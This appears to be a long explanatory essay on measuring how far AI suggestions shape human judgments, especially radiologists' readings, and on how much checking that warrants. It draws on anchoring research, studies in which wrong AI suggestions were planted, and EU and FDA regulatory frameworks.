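# How much to check AI work that partly shapes a human judgment

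## How AI help enters a human judgment, and why its share is hard to measure

A radiologist may now use an AI system to help look for lung cancer on a CT scan, but still signs the report alone. In some courts, offices and software companies, AI also does part of the work and a person makes the final decision. Whoever is responsible for the result must decide how much to check it. More checking makes sense when the AI had more influence on the decision and when a mistake would do more harm. But that influence is hard to see, even for the person who made the decision.

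The AI can affect the radiologist's report in three ways. It can suggest an answer, such as by circling a spot in the lung and giving a probability of cancer. It can triage, which means sorting cases by estimated urgency or risk before people look at them. This determines what the radiologist looks at and when, and it may put the scan at the top of the morning's list or leave it until evening. The AI can also draft the report, which the radiologist then corrects and signs. Some products do all three.

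A radiologist can see an AI suggestion and disagree with it, but triage adds nothing to the image that they could dispute. They may read the scan just as they would have otherwise, only nine hours later, at the end of a shift, and expecting a scan so far down the list to be normal. A draft report has a more diffuse influence, because it determines which findings get a sentence and how firmly the sentence is worded. If the draft omits a finding, the radiologist has to think of it unprompted. The AI's influence is harder still to measure in a conversation with a chatbot. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system affects framing, wording and ideas over many exchanges, and that nobody can cleanly separate what the user contributed from what the model did.

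Anchoring is the tendency for a value or answer seen first to pull later judgments towards it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) summarises the classic explanation by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. A radiologist who would have put the chance of cancer at 20% might settle on 50% after first seeing the AI's estimate of 70%. A colleague's opinion can act as an anchor just as well as an AI's.

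Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can occur even where the machine displays nothing, as when someone reading a lung image passes quickly over an area the software left unmarked.

### The judgment that nobody observes

The AI's contribution is the difference between the judgment a person makes with its output and the one they would have made without it. When an AI circles a spot on a scan in red and the radiologist orders a biopsy, the AI contributed nothing to that decision if the radiologist would have ordered the biopsy anyway, however prominent the circle was. It accounts for the whole change if they would otherwise have sent the patient home.

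Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use a notation from statistics. For a given case, D(1) is the decision the person makes with the AI's recommendation and D(0) is the decision they make without it. If 1 means ordering a biopsy and 0 means not ordering one, the AI's contribution is D(1) − D(0), which equals 1 if the AI brought about the biopsy, −1 if it prevented one and 0 if it made no difference. The radiologist either saw the recommendation or did not, so the hospital learns only D(1) or D(0). A repeat reading does not supply the missing value, because the radiologist may remember the scan, and a different radiologist has a different unaided judgment.

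Automation bias is hard to establish after the event for the same reason. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, names this bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it will be difficult to prove that it occurred in a particular oversight system. One would have to know what the unbiased outcome would have been, which nobody knows for many decisions.

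The AI's effect is easier to measure across a group of cases than in a single case. Suppose a hospital shows the AI's output on 5,000 randomly chosen scans and hides it on 5,000 others. The two groups will be alike on average, apart from the AI. If radiologists order 600 biopsies in the group with the AI's output and 450 in the other, the output added about 150. With only 500 scans in each group, the same gap in rates could easily be luck. Nobody can tell which patients account for the extra 150. That figure is also a net one, so the AI might have prompted 250 biopsies and prevented 100. To compare what happened to the patients afterwards, Ben-Michael and colleagues add the condition that the AI's recommendation must affect the outcome only through the human decision. This condition would fail if, say, patients heard about the recommendation and acted on it themselves.

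### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Many organisations have no such comparison and look instead at how often people agree with the AI, which can mislead. In an invented example, a radiologist labels each of 100 scans suspicious or clear. Unaided, they would differ from the AI on 10 scans. When they can see the AI's answer, they differ on 3.

The hospital's records show 97% agreement between the radiologist and the AI. Of the 97 matching answers, 90 would have matched without the AI, so it changed at least seven judgments. (It changed more if it also led the radiologist away from some calls on which the two would have agreed.) A manager who sees only the 97% might wrongly conclude that the AI decides nearly everything, or that it merely confirms what the radiologist thinks. The records would look the same for a colleague whose unaided calls already matched the AI's on 97 scans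 and who changed none of them, even though the AI would have contributed nothing.

Researchers have therefore tried other fractions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice and found that eight reported the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the AI's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when their own answer differs from it. When the two answers match, following either one gives the same result, so reliance has no meaning.

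| Measure | What it counts | The radiologist in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's | 97 of 100 |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed after seeing the AI's | 7 of 100 |
| Reliance level | Initial differences that end with the AI's answer | 7 of 10 |

So the same readings can yield 97%, 7% or 70%, and we can't tell from any of these figures whether the changes were improvements. There are two possible calls, so on each of the seven scans where the judgment changed, either the AI or the unaided radiologist was right. The radiologist made seven fewer errors if the AI was right on all seven, and seven more if it was wrong on all of them. If it was right on four and wrong on three, the net gain was one correct reading.

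Over-reliance means doing worse with AI help than without it on cases where the AI is wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe an older, looser scheme, still used in about half of the studies they reviewed, that counts any acceptance of a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake alone. Someone should still catch that mistake, but the AI did not change the person's judgment.

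Some changed judgments also do more harm than others. Guo and colleagues suggest measuring losses by the decision's payoff, not just by how often people follow the AI. A radiologist who defers to the AI loses little on average when the AI and their own reading are about equally likely to be right, but loses much more when the AI's judgment is much weaker. If neither carries any information, every level of reliance gives equally bad results.

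When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure the AI's influence using the weight of advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. A radiologist who first measures a nodule at 6 mm, sees the AI's 10 mm and reports 9 mm has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. Drafted text has no equally natural scale, but one candidate is edit distance, which counts the changes between two versions.

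Asking the radiologist doesn't reliably show how much the AI contributed either, because they would have to guess what they would have concluded without it. Questionnaires about trust don't measure its contribution. As Raees and Papangelis observe, people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on one they don't trust much. Time spent is ambiguous too. A twenty-second reading could mean that the scan was easy or that the radiologist accepted the AI's answer without checking it, and four minutes could have gone to a thorough search of the lungs or to reading the AI's explanation.

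### Contribution is not the same as risk

Even if a hospital knew how much an AI contributed to its decisions, it would not know how much verification effort (time, number of people or depth of inquiry) to spend, because that also depends on the AI's reliability and the harm a wrong decision would do. An AI that gives every incoming scan a standard file name may determine the name in all cases, but if it is nearly always right, an occasional check is enough. A system that changes the decision about whether to remove part of a lung in one patient out of a thousand has a tiny average contribution but deserves much closer attention.

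Drug regulators already assess influence and harm separately. The *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency brought into effect in July, covers computer models, including AI models, that companies use as evidence about drugs. Companies rate "model influence" and "consequence of wrong decision" each as low, medium or high, combine the two into a rating of model risk, and evaluate the model in proportion to that risk.

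The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), proposes much the same method and includes two invented cases. In one, an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, independently of the AI. This lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

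Applying this to the radiologist has a weakness, because the EMA guideline defines influence as the intended weight of the model's results, which a company states and justifies in advance. The AI's actual contribution can differ greatly from that. For example, a hospital may introduce an AI only as a second opinion and rate its influence as low, while its radiologists drop their own reading in seven out of ten disagreements with it. Researchers have also proposed formulas for how much to check, and any formula that uses influence as an input will have the same problem if its value is a guess.

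Under the EU's AI Act, how a system is regulated can also depend on how much it influences a decision. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as some in education and criminal justice. Article 6, in the European Commission's text of the Act, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines as saying that a provider cannot label a system low risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". That seems right, because a person's signature doesn't show whether they changed their mind. For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 of the same text requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. According to Danish Standards' *Digital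 Omnibus for AI approved*, these rules will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products.

### Who counts as an independent checker

An obvious way to check the radiologist is to have a second one read the scan. The value of this depends on the two making different mistakes. If each misses one cancer in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. Real readers do less well, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. Now suppose both readers see AI output with nothing marked, and each overlooks half of the cancers the AI missed. Even if their misses are otherwise unrelated, both will overlook a quarter of those cancers, and two radiologists will have signed each mistaken report.

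A checker who has seen the AI's output is therefore not an independent check on it. Hiding the output from the second reader helps only if the hospital also hides the first reader's report, which the AI may have shaped. When the AI triages scans, a checker who looks only at those near the top of its list will miss any cancer at the bottom, so the checker needs a sample from the whole list.

The AI Act's rule on double checking illustrates how easily people overlook an AI's influence on the people checking it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 forbids acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Both people may start from the match the system proposed, so it can influence both judgments even if they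 work separately. Showing them several candidates without revealing the system's choice would be a better test.

Three methods help recover what ordinary records leave out. In an answer-first protocol, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's output. This closely approximates their unaided judgment on the same case, though someone who knows the AI's answer is coming may not try as hard. Random withholding hides the AI's output on randomly chosen cases, as in the hospital with 10,000 scans, so that judgments made with and without it can be compared. A planted error is a wrong AI output inserted on purpose to see whether the person catches it. In live work, someone has to make sure the error never reaches the patient.

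## Anchoring experiments on time and order

An answer-first protocol is worth the effort only if seeing someone else's answer changes how people judge a case. The best-known evidence that it does comes from an experiment without computers, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people given 10 and 45 among people given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

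People can also anchor on their own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. Both groups had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, and both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

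*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for publication bias. The effect seems to shrink or vanish when the number is merely nearby and nobody asks people to consider it, but an AI's suggested diagnosis is hardly incidental. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 estimates and concluded that tests of susceptibility to anchoring do not measure individuals reliably, so hospitals could not rely on such tests to choose checkers who resist anchors.

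### Why people stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to people adjusting from the anchor but stopping too soon. A rival explanation, selective accessibility, attributes it to what people recall. Someone who has just considered whether the figure could be 65% has thought of reasons for a high number, such as how many countries Africa has. They still have those reasons in mind when they make their own estimate, and they give less attention to evidence for a lower figure.

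It may also be sensible to stop adjusting early, because at some point a further adjustment takes more time than the reduction in error is worth. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this idea by penalizing time and error separately. Participants saw ten past departure times for a bus and then predicted when a commuter would get on it. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both or neither.

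In one of the two experiments, the researchers supplied an anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time. People moved 24.5% of the way from the anchor to the right answer when only time was penalized, and 44.4% when only errors were. In the other experiment, people found their own starting points, and the corresponding figures were 19.6% and 57.8%.

These results seem to conflict with the 1974 finding that payoffs made no difference. One possible reason is that people making predictions about the bus passengers had ten departures to think about, so extra effort could improve their answers, whereas most people guessing about the United Nations had little other knowledge to use. Still, Lieder and colleagues' participants stopped well short of the right answer even when they were penalized only for errors.

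The best way to check an AI's work depends on why people anchor. If they are saving effort, more time or higher stakes should weaken the anchor. If they are recalling selectively, they may spend the extra time finding more reasons to agree with the AI, and it would be better to hide its answer at first or ask for evidence against it. Even if stopping early is rational for the person deciding, it may be bad for others. A radiologist with forty scans left to read benefits most from reading quickly, but the patient suffers most of the harm if the radiologist misses a cancer.

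### A model of how much weight the AI gets

Rastogi and colleagues wrote the pull of an AI's answer into a formula for decisions with two possible answers. In words, it is:

final odds = (evidence odds)ᵃ × (AI odds)ᵇ × (prior odds)ᶜ

The prior odds are how likely the person thought an answer was before looking at the case. The evidence odds are how much more probable the evidence would be if that answer were right than if it were wrong, and the AI odds are the same ratio for the AI's output. The person accepts the answer if the final odds are above 1. For an ideally rational person, the powers on all three odds equal 1. Anchoring means that b, the power on the AI odds, is above 1. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believed, means that c, the power on the prior odds, is above 1. Selective recall distorts the evidence odds.

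Suppose an AI flags a lung scan as cancer, and the radiologist had no prior leaning, so the prior odds are 1. The image looks six times more typical of a healthy lung, so the evidence odds are 1 to 6. The AI flags cancer four times as often when it is present as when it is absent, so the AI odds are 4 to 1. The product is 4/6, or 0.67, which is below 1, so a rational radiologist rejects the AI's answer. With b at 1.5, the AI odds become 4^1.5 = 8, the product is 1.33, and the radiologist accepts. Without the AI, the radiologist would have said there was no cancer, so the AI contributes nothing to the decision in the first case and accounts for all of it in the second.

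The tipping point is a power of about 1.29. But anchoring with a power of 1.5 changes only fairly close calls. If the evidence odds were 1 to 20, the product would be 0.4, and the radiologist would still reject the answer.

The formula also shows why anchoring is hard to tell from misplaced trust. A radiologist who wrongly believes that the AI odds are 8 to 1, and weighs them rationally, also ends up at 1.33. Accurate figures on the AI's errors should help someone who overrates it, but may do little for someone who knows the figures and is still drawn to its answer. The formula can also overweight the AI when it and the person look at the same image. Rastogi and colleagues assume that, given the correct answer, the person's reading of the evidence is independent of the AI's output. If both respond to the same misleading shadow, multiplying their odds counts that shadow twice, and even a power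 of 1 gives the AI too much weight.

### Giving people more time

Rastogi and colleagues then ran two early experiments on anchoring to AI. In the first, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students while seeing the AI's prediction. Each block of nine students allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and workers could not move on early. The researchers planted errors by reversing correct AI predictions for eight students.

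People disagreed with 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed on about 10% of the other cases at both time limits, so the extra time did not simply make them more contrary. But they still accepted a third of the planted errors at 25 seconds, and because nobody worked without the AI, we can't tell how many of those cases they would have misjudged anyway. The researchers had also told them that the AI was 85% accurate, when only 58.3% of the predictions shown in the test were right, so some of the agreement may have come from reasonably believing that figure.

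The second experiment tested how to divide a limited amount of time. Rastogi and colleagues proved that the best policy is to spend as little as possible on the AI's high-confidence answers and the rest on its low-confidence ones, provided that extra time improves accuracy on the low-confidence answers and reduces it on the high-confidence ones. They tried this policy with 479 people in five groups. The participants saw three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had information to add.

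| Group | Seconds per student | Correct overall | Correct where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with its confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The last column shows clear over-reliance. Given 25 seconds, people got 61.8% of these cases right without AI, but only 37.5% when they saw a wrong answer from it. The longer time on its own barely helped, as people with equal or random time did almost as well. Only the group that also saw the AI's confidence did noticeably better, but no group saw the confidence without the special timing, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

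Overall accuracy barely differed between the policies, and none of them beat people working alone. The AI helped people when it was right about as much as it hurt them when it was wrong. The assumption behind the proof also seems to have failed in part. On high-confidence answers, people under the new policy who did not see the AI's confidence agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups given equal or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that reserving the longer time slots for low-confidence answers made the AI look worse than it was.

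### Who goes first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied how order affects professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then revealed the AI's findings and could revise their own.

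The final answers matched the AI's 91% of the time in the AI-first group and 89% in the answer-first group. Neither figure is very informative by itself, because most findings were absent in most dogs. The AI flagged only 11% of possible findings, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group marked it present 71% of the time and the answer-first group 65%.

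Fogliato and colleagues also isolated part of the AI's influence without hiding its output. A red triangle appeared next to a finding once the AI's confidence reached 60%. In the AI-first group, radiologists marked 20% of findings as present when the confidence was just below 60% and 48% when it was just above. In the answer-first group, the shares were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence hardly differs between findings just below and just above the threshold, so most of each jump probably comes from the triangle. This method measures influence only on borderline findings, but a hospital could apply it to ordinary records from any tool that has a fixed threshold.

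The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so following it was often right. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, when the AI was correct, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the answer-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right less often, at 62% against 66%. Across all findings the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%, and the AI alone reached 94%. For findings that needed immediate care, the AI's extra influence on the AI-first group was close to zero. Radiologists marked 67% of those flagged findings as present in one group and 65% in the other. That fits the idea that people put in more effort when an error would be more serious, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results.

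Answer-first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, features that push people to think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photo of a meal and choose a replacement. Some participants answered first, some waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

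When the simulated AI misread the photo, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient only 8% of the time and followed the AI 64% of the time. With forcing, they were right 27% of the time and followed it 48% of the time. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, forcing made no difference. People were correct 57% of the time with forcing, 56% when they saw the suggestion at once, and 42% with no AI. The forcing figures pool the three designs, so they don't show the effect of answering first by itself.

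### What the 2026 experiments added

The AI in these earlier experiments was often weak. Rastogi and colleagues' second model was right 60% of the time, and Buçinca and colleagues set theirs to recognise the key ingredient in 75% of photos. Someone who defers to a much better system will be right more often, but may get less practice at noticing its errors.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, came closer to getting an unaided judgment from each expert on each case. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. With a ten-second countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's first estimate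 fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Those weights probably overstate the AI's contribution somewhat, because everyone did the unaided round first and nobody repeated the task without the AI. A second look alone might have moved some estimates closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the AI's estimates where those were accurate.

Whether the AI helped in this study also depends on what counts as an error. With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the reference values on average. But laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so in practice it may matter most whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, but they divide by all 560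 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert's first judgment was correct and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change the number of these errors, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without, but it made them larger. They missed the reference value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

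*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after the background information for an estimate. Those who saw the anchor first moved 51% of the distance from it to the true value, and those who saw it afterwards moved 68%. This suggests that reading the case before the advice may help a little, even if the person doesn't write anything down. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because the paper reports 0.52 standard deviations but its averages imply nearly 0.8.

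People can also change how they decide without much change in their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a text contained a theme, under five designs that ranged from no AI to an AI that offered evidence without a recommendation. It mainly measures sensitivity, or how well people tell texts with the theme from texts without it, and, separately, the decision criterion, or how readily they say yes. For example, a radiologist might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy scans when working alone, but catch 90% and wrongly flag 34% with an AI. Their sensitivity, in this sense, is practically unchanged, and on an equal mix of scans their accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%. But they now send many more healthy people for further tests, and a hospital that tracked accuracy alone might conclude that the AI had almost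 no effect.

### What an answer-first protocol measures

The main attraction of having people answer before they see the AI's output is that their revisions can be counted. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the group that answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the output. Those 70 were 5% of the answers that had initially differed from the AI's.

The answer-first protocol also changes the influence it is meant to measure, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. The revisions imply that the answer-first radiologists agreed with the AI on roughly 88% of findings before they saw its output. If those first answers fairly represent what the AI-first group would have concluded alone, seeing the AI's output at the start raised agreement by two or three percentage points, while seeing it afterwards raised agreement by about half a point.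 With 19 radiologists the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hospital would underestimate the AI's influence in normal use if it counted revisions during a month-long answer-first trial and then went back to showing the AI's output immediately.

Counting revisions also misses cases where the answer stays the same but the person becomes more certain. A radiologist who goes from 60% to 95% sure of a finding after the AI agrees may no longer ask a colleague to look. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment on self-diagnosis that tracks changes in confidence and response time as well as changes of diagnosis. Participants give a diagnosis, hear an AI voice confirm or contradict it, and decide again. The protocol still can't detect influence from before the person opened the case, such as where an AI had placed it in a sorted list.

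It is unclear whether answering before seeing the AI's output takes radiologists longer. Fogliato and colleagues expected it to, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Reading speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The radiologists who answered first did feel slower, and they found the AI useful for 17% of images, against 36% in the other group. A busy department may soon drop a protocol that makes a tool feel useless, even if it takes no extra time.

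The more serious doubt is whether people's first answers show what they would have decided without AI. If people make less effort when errors matter less, they have a reason to rush an answer that they can revise a minute later. Their first answers would then be worse than their unaided judgments, and the AI would seem to contribute more than it does. None of these experiments tested for this. A hospital could do so by withholding the AI output on a random share of scans and telling radiologists this before they start each one. On the other scans, radiologists would answer before seeing the output and could then revise. If they were no more accurate on the scans without AI than in their first answers on the others, the hospital could treat those first answers as a reasonable measure of what they would have decided alone.

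## Wrong AI suggestions shown to radiologists

Hiding an AI's output at random shows how it affects radiologists overall. But a good AI makes few mistakes, so a hospital could wait a long time to learn what happens when it is wrong. Researchers can learn this faster by planting errors. They use cases with known answers and compare how often people are right when the AI's suggestion is correct and when it is wrong. Employers can also plant errors to keep paid checkers attentive, and researchers have planted them in draft reports, but the method is simplest when the answer is a single number.

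Mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, are well suited to studying the effect of wrong AI suggestions because radiologists rate what they see on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 is normal, and category 2 is a harmless finding. Category 3 is probably harmless and usually leads to another scan within months. Category 4 is suspicious and category 5 is very probably cancer, and both usually lead to a biopsy. Rating a category 4 finding as category 3 can therefore delay a cancer diagnosis, while confusing categories 1 and 2 makes no difference to the patient.

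Researchers need to plant enough errors to measure their effect, but not so many that people stop trusting the system. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists classify both breasts in 15 mammograms, and made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong. Six were wrong by one category and two by two categories, because large errors are rarer in practice and could reveal that the errors were planted. Four were too high and four too low. The researchers told participants that the AI was real. They left out category 0, which means an incomplete assessment, and category 6, which requires a biopsy result. They also used no mammograms in category 1, so that nobody would lose marks for a distinction that doesn't matter.

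### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. Its suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
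|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, correctly judged fewer than six of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. The inexperienced group got two or three. When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a department that reviewed only those cases would not have noticed how much they differed. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. For those suggestions, they averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, against 2.4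 in the middle group and 1.2 among the very experienced.

The researchers made up the suggestions, and a 30% error rate is far higher than a hospital should accept. No radiologist read the mammograms without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 59.9-point fall combines the benefit of right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones, so it doesn't measure the AI's contribution. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 65% right by themselves, the right suggestions added about 15 points and the wrong ones took away about 45. If they would have got only 40% right, the right suggestions added 40 points and the wrong ones took away 20. Both possibilities fit the results, assuming the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on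 doctors' reasoning, grades such evidence of harm as a "signal", a level below a demonstrated effect.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues got a similar result. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The two teams shared several members, so this is not a fully independent replication. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, and they were right 65% of the time when they clicked and 61% when they didn't. This difference is only a rough guide to the AI's contribution, because they tended not to click when a breast was clearly normal or clearly abnormal.

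### The same fall at lower error rates

An AI with a 30% error rate makes 30 wrong suggestions per 100 mammograms. If each lowers the chance of a correct reading by 60 percentage points, the wrong suggestions cause 18 wrong readings. With a 5% error rate, they cause three. These figures compare the AI with one that is never wrong. A hospital would have to compare it with radiologists working alone to learn whether it does more good than harm.

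For the inexperienced group, expected accuracy with the AI is 79.7% minus 59.9 points times the AI's error rate, or 61.7% at a 30% error rate and 76.7% at 5%. If the same radiologists would get 70% right alone, the AI improves their accuracy when it is wrong less than about 16% of the time and lowers it when it is wrong more often. So radiologists can be highly prone to automation bias and still benefit from an accurate AI. In a study reported by RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and detected cancer more accurately on average with real AI support than without it.

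The fall in accuracy may well change with the error rate, though, because radiologists who rarely see the AI make a mistake have less reason to look for one. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the breast radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that people used to a good system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update. But the fall for the inexperienced radiologists cannot exceed 79.7 points, which is what it would be if they got every wrongly labelled mammogram wrong. At a 5% error rate, they would then lose four correct readings per 100 instead of three. The error rate therefore matters more than the exact size of the fall, and hospitals should measure that rate regularly, as Clauser also recommends.

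The fall could also be smaller in practice. A real AI probably makes many of its errors on faint or ambiguous findings, which radiologists would often misread anyway. More of the final readings would then be wrong, but the AI would have changed fewer of them. Radiologists' knowledge of the system also matters. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which people's over-reliance on a computer aid depended on what they were told about it.

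Even three wrong readings per 100 would mean 3,000 in a screening programme that reads 100,000 mammograms. Some would be harmless one-category errors and others missed cancers, but both count equally in the experiment's percentages.

### Real misses and real false alarms

Researchers can use cases that a real AI got wrong instead of inventing errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave 60 mammograms to ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme in Britain. The readers first worked without AI, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed a cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without the AI and only 39% with it. Eye-tracking suggests that the readers also searched a little less with the AI, fixing their gaze on 0.44 points per second, down from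 0.47.

On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone and only two did with the AI. The AI had given its marks on that image suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried.

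Another possible explanation is that the readers had become less inclined to call women back by the AI round, which always came second. They would then have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women. A second round without AI for half of the readers would have shown how much of the change was due to the AI.

A smaller study of brain scans avoided this problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. For half of the scans, the reading with AI came first. On ten scans, an AI in routine use had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

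The three inexperienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 false AI findings as certainly absent without AI, but only seven with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The three very experienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 as certainly absent both with and without AI. Yet the inexperienced group also gained most from the AI, finding all of the real aneurysms with it and 69% without. Taking it away from them would prevent some needless scans but cause them to miss some aneurysms. The researchers chose the scans for the AI's true and false alarms, so the results provide little evidence about how readers would do when the AI misses an aneurysm.

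Radiologists do not always give an AI more weight than they give a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high when a wrong first opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. The trade site DOTmed reports that in a Swedish screening trial with about 55,000 women, clinicians called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The AI can't have had much influence on most of the decisions about women whom it alone had flagged.

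### The right category and the wrong decision

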